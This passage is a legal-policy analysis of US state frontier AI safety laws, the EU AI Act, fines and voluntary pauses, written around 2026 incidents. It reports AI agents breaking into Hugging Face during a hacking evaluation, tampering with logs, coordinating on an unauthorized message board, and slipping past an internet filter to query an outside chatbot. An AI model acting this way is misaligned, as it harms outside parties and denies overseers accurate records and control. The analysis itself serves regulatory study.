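SB 53 was in force when OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, so the attack helps show what the law requires developers to report. The law lists four kinds of critical safety incident. Three require an injury, a death or a catastrophe, and the attack caused none of these. The fourth covers a model that deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to provoke such behavior, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk. The agents tampered with logs and coordinated on an unauthorized message board during a test of hacking skills. A lawyer could argue that this conduct fits the fourth kind, but OpenAI's lawyers could answer that the agents were cheating on a test and that this did not increase the risk of catastrophe.

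SB 1047 defined reportable incidents more broadly, including any that demonstrably increased the risk of a critical harm because a model acted without a user's request or because technical controls failed critically. That describes the attack fairly well, and perhaps also the unauthorized internet access that one OpenAI team saw in late May. The developer would have had 72 hours to tell the attorney general. A report from OpenAI in late May would have reached officials about six weeks before the attack.

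SB 1047's ban on unreasonably risky models would not have applied, because it exempted training and "reasonable evaluation", and the attack came out of an evaluation. OpenAI was also able to shut the tests down, and did so once it understood what was happening. The parts of the bill that would have been useful here are the early report and the duty to state in advance what would trigger a shutdown.

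SB 1047 would also have required developers to take reasonable care that people could trace a model's actions back to it. This could have helped Hugging Face in July, when it had the attacker's records but did not know whose model had produced them. But this duty, too, would have applied only when a developer was about to release a model or use it for something other than testing.

### New York and Illinois

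New York's RAISE Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. The version the legislature passed in 2025 barred large developers from releasing models that would create an unreasonable risk of critical harm. The governor negotiated changes that brought the act close to California's disclosure model, but developers have 72 hours to report an incident, compared with 15 days in California. A new office in the state's Department of Financial Services will oversee it. The maximum penalty is $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones.

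Illinois's SB 315, which Governor JB Pritzker signed on July 6, 2026, adds a requirement for outside audits but is otherwise very similar to the other two laws, according to DLA Piper's *The Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act* (2026). Large developers must publish a framework, report on new models before deploying them, and hire an independent auditor every year, and the law also has rules on publishing audit results, according to LegiScan's *IL SB0315* (2026). They must report a critical incident to the state's emergency management agency and the attorney general within 72 hours, or 24 hours if it could soon kill or seriously injure someone, according to the Illinois Senate GOP's *New Law Establishes AI Safety and Transparency Standards* (2026).

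The Illinois law takes effect in January 2027, but Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) notes that the law's framework and audit duties don't apply until January 2028. The firm also thinks the three states together have set a de facto national standard, because developers offer the same models everywhere.

The audits address a gap. Before the governor signed the bill, Akerman observed that neither California nor New York had a clear way to verify that developers follow their own frameworks. An auditor might, for example, discover that a company's monitoring software does not run on its most dangerous tests, as was the case at OpenAI in July 2026. But Akerman describes the Illinois audit as comparing a developer's conduct with its own stated protocols, so a company that never promised to monitor those tests could pass. A company with a vague protocol can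 also pass more easily than one that commits to specific safeguards.

Another Illinois bill, the *Artificial Intelligence Public Safety and Child Protection Transparency Act*, is stricter. As introduced, it would require a safety plan that, if carried out, would prevent unreasonable catastrophic risk. It would also forbid large developers to use or deploy a model that posed such a risk. The ban covers "use" as well as deployment and states no exception for testing, so it could apply to a developer's internal tests. Reportable incidents would include a loss of control that shows a materially greater risk, even if nobody is hurt.

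### What other governments can stop

The European Union's AI Act gives officials more power over a model than any of the three states does. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test and secure those models, reduce "systemic" risks and report serious incidents. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to enforce these duties. It can demand documents, evaluate a model itself or through independent experts, and ask the developer to restrict, withdraw or recall it. A developer that refuses risks a fine of up to 3% of its worldwide annual revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher.

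This power can be used before anyone is harmed, but the act generally does not apply to research and testing before a developer puts a model on the market. The model that caused most of the damage at Hugging Face had no customers, so the act probably did not cover it.

Two Asian countries also let officials intervene before harm occurs. South Korea's AI Basic Act, in force since January 2026, allows the science minister to order a company to stop or correct a violation, but a company that ignores the order risks a fine of only 30 million won, roughly $20,000. Under China's 2023 rules on generative AI, regulators can suspend a service offered to the public if the provider refuses to correct a violation or the violation is serious.

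The next table gives the four answers for the main American laws and the European one.

| Law | Before training or release | Who checks | Can anyone order a stop? | What follows a breach |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| California SB 1047 (vetoed) | Before training: security, shutdown capability, protocol. Before release: risk assessment, safeguards, no unreasonable risk | A yearly outside auditor; the attorney general on request | A court, at the attorney general's request, even before harm | Injunction; up to 10% or 30% of computing cost if there is harm or imminent danger |
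| California SB 53 (in force) | Published framework; risk report no later than release | Nobody routinely; a state office reviews incident reports | Nobody under this law | Up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act (January 2027) | Similar to SB 53 | A new state office | No approval needed; a halt would take a court | Up to $1 million, then $3 million |
| Illinois SB 315 (January 2027; framework and audits 2028) | Similar to SB 53 | A yearly outside auditor | No approval needed; a halt would take a court | Civil penalties |
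| EU AI Act (enforceable since August 2026) | Testing and risk reduction for the most capable models | The European Commission, with outside experts if it wishes | The Commission can ask for restriction, withdrawal or recall | Up to 3% of worldwide revenue or €15 million |

### When a duty ends in a fine

A fine for breaking an advance duty avoids most of the problems with damages, because the state can collect it before anybody is hurt. But if the fine is the only sanction, it shares some of the weakness of an after-the-fact remedy. The state can impose it only after the developer has taken the dangerous step, and the developer can weigh the fine against the cost of obeying.

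In the terms used earlier for damages, a developer that considers only money will comply with a duty when

cost of complying < q × F

where F is the fine and q is the chance of having to pay it. Under SB 53, F is at most $1 million for each violation. The smallest company that the law calls large earns that much in less than 18 hours. Even if q were 1, the fine alone would not persuade a company to delay a release by a week for safety testing that its framework had promised, if a week's delay cost it $10 million. A court could count several violations, and the publicity might hurt more than the money, but neither is certain.

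A fine of up to $1 million can still give developers a good reason to meet the cheaper duties, since publishing a framework or sending a report to the Office of Emergency Services costs far less than that. It is a weaker incentive for expensive safeguards, which are often the ones that matter for a catastrophe. SB 1047's penalty would have grown with the cost of the model, and the European fine grows with the company's revenue. Neither grows with the harm, so even a $600 million fine would be small compared with a $10 trillion catastrophe.

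The laws also let a developer weaken its own commitments. Under SB 53, a company that materially changes its framework must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days, but it does not need anyone's consent. Because breaking the framework is a violation, a company that expects to miss a commitment has a reason to change the framework first.

An injunction clause or a recall power largely prevents a company from paying once and continuing, because a company that disobeys a court faces contempt. Officials must still find out in time to use either power.

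### Voluntary measures, and who decides to stop

Developers have promised more than American law requires. On September 29, 2026, President Trump and six companies (Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI) signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The Associated Press reported that it covers internal controls, an external auditor and a committee of each company's board. The accord is voluntary and nobody can enforce it in court, so a developer that ignored its auditor would not be liable under it, though NDTV Profit's *'Robust Internal Control'* (2026) quotes Trump calling it "morally binding".

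Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, also promised on September 12 to let outside evaluators work inside the company, and Altman said OpenAI would match the commitment. Evaluators inside a company could see an alert like the one of June 27 on the day it appeared, whereas METR and Redwood had to reconstruct events weeks later from logs that OpenAI showed them. Such access would address the shortage of information that makes every legal power to stop a model hard to use. But no law requires the arrangement, so the developer can still restrict what the evaluators see or end their access.

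The pauses of 2026 show how developers now decide to stop. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI halted some of the training of its latest models for two weeks and delayed its largest planned reinforcement learning run until August 28, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026). Anthropic stopped its external hacking evaluations and paused its riskier training environments for several weeks, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026). On September 20, an OpenAI agent in training got past an internet filter and asked an outside chatbot questions. OpenAI stopped that run and then paused other training, testing and tool use by its most capable models, Press Trust of India reported. It also shelved the October release of a model that had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests, according to Reuters.

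In each case the evidence came from the company's own systems, and the company decided when to stop and when it was safe to resume. No statute set the threshold. The evidence was much weaker than a court would normally accept. An agent that asks a chatbot a question has not caused irreparable harm, and a judge applying *Winter* would very likely not have ordered a halt because of it. Developers can therefore act earlier than courts, which matters a great deal when harm is irreversible.

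But the same company had let its tests continue after the June 27 alert. A developer may also find it harder to stop when a rival is close behind. In February 2026, Anthropic rewrote its safety policy and dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* (2026) reports that the company would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. A legal duty to pause would remove that reason to continue, at least among the companies it covered.

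### Federal attempts to override the states

Congress could replace the state laws or abolish them. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI regulation from a budget bill. In a December 2025 executive order, Trump told the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court and asked his advisers to draft legislation overriding many of them. SB 53 gives way wherever federal law pre-empts it, as SB 1047 would have done. It also lets California accept compliance with an equivalent federal reporting rule.

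The Senate draft of September 2026 would override state AI laws and give the federal government the power to block unsafe models, as Stan reported. None of the three states has given an agency that power. If Congress passed only the override, developers would no longer have to publish frameworks and report incidents to the states, and Illinois's first audits, due in 2028, would not take place.
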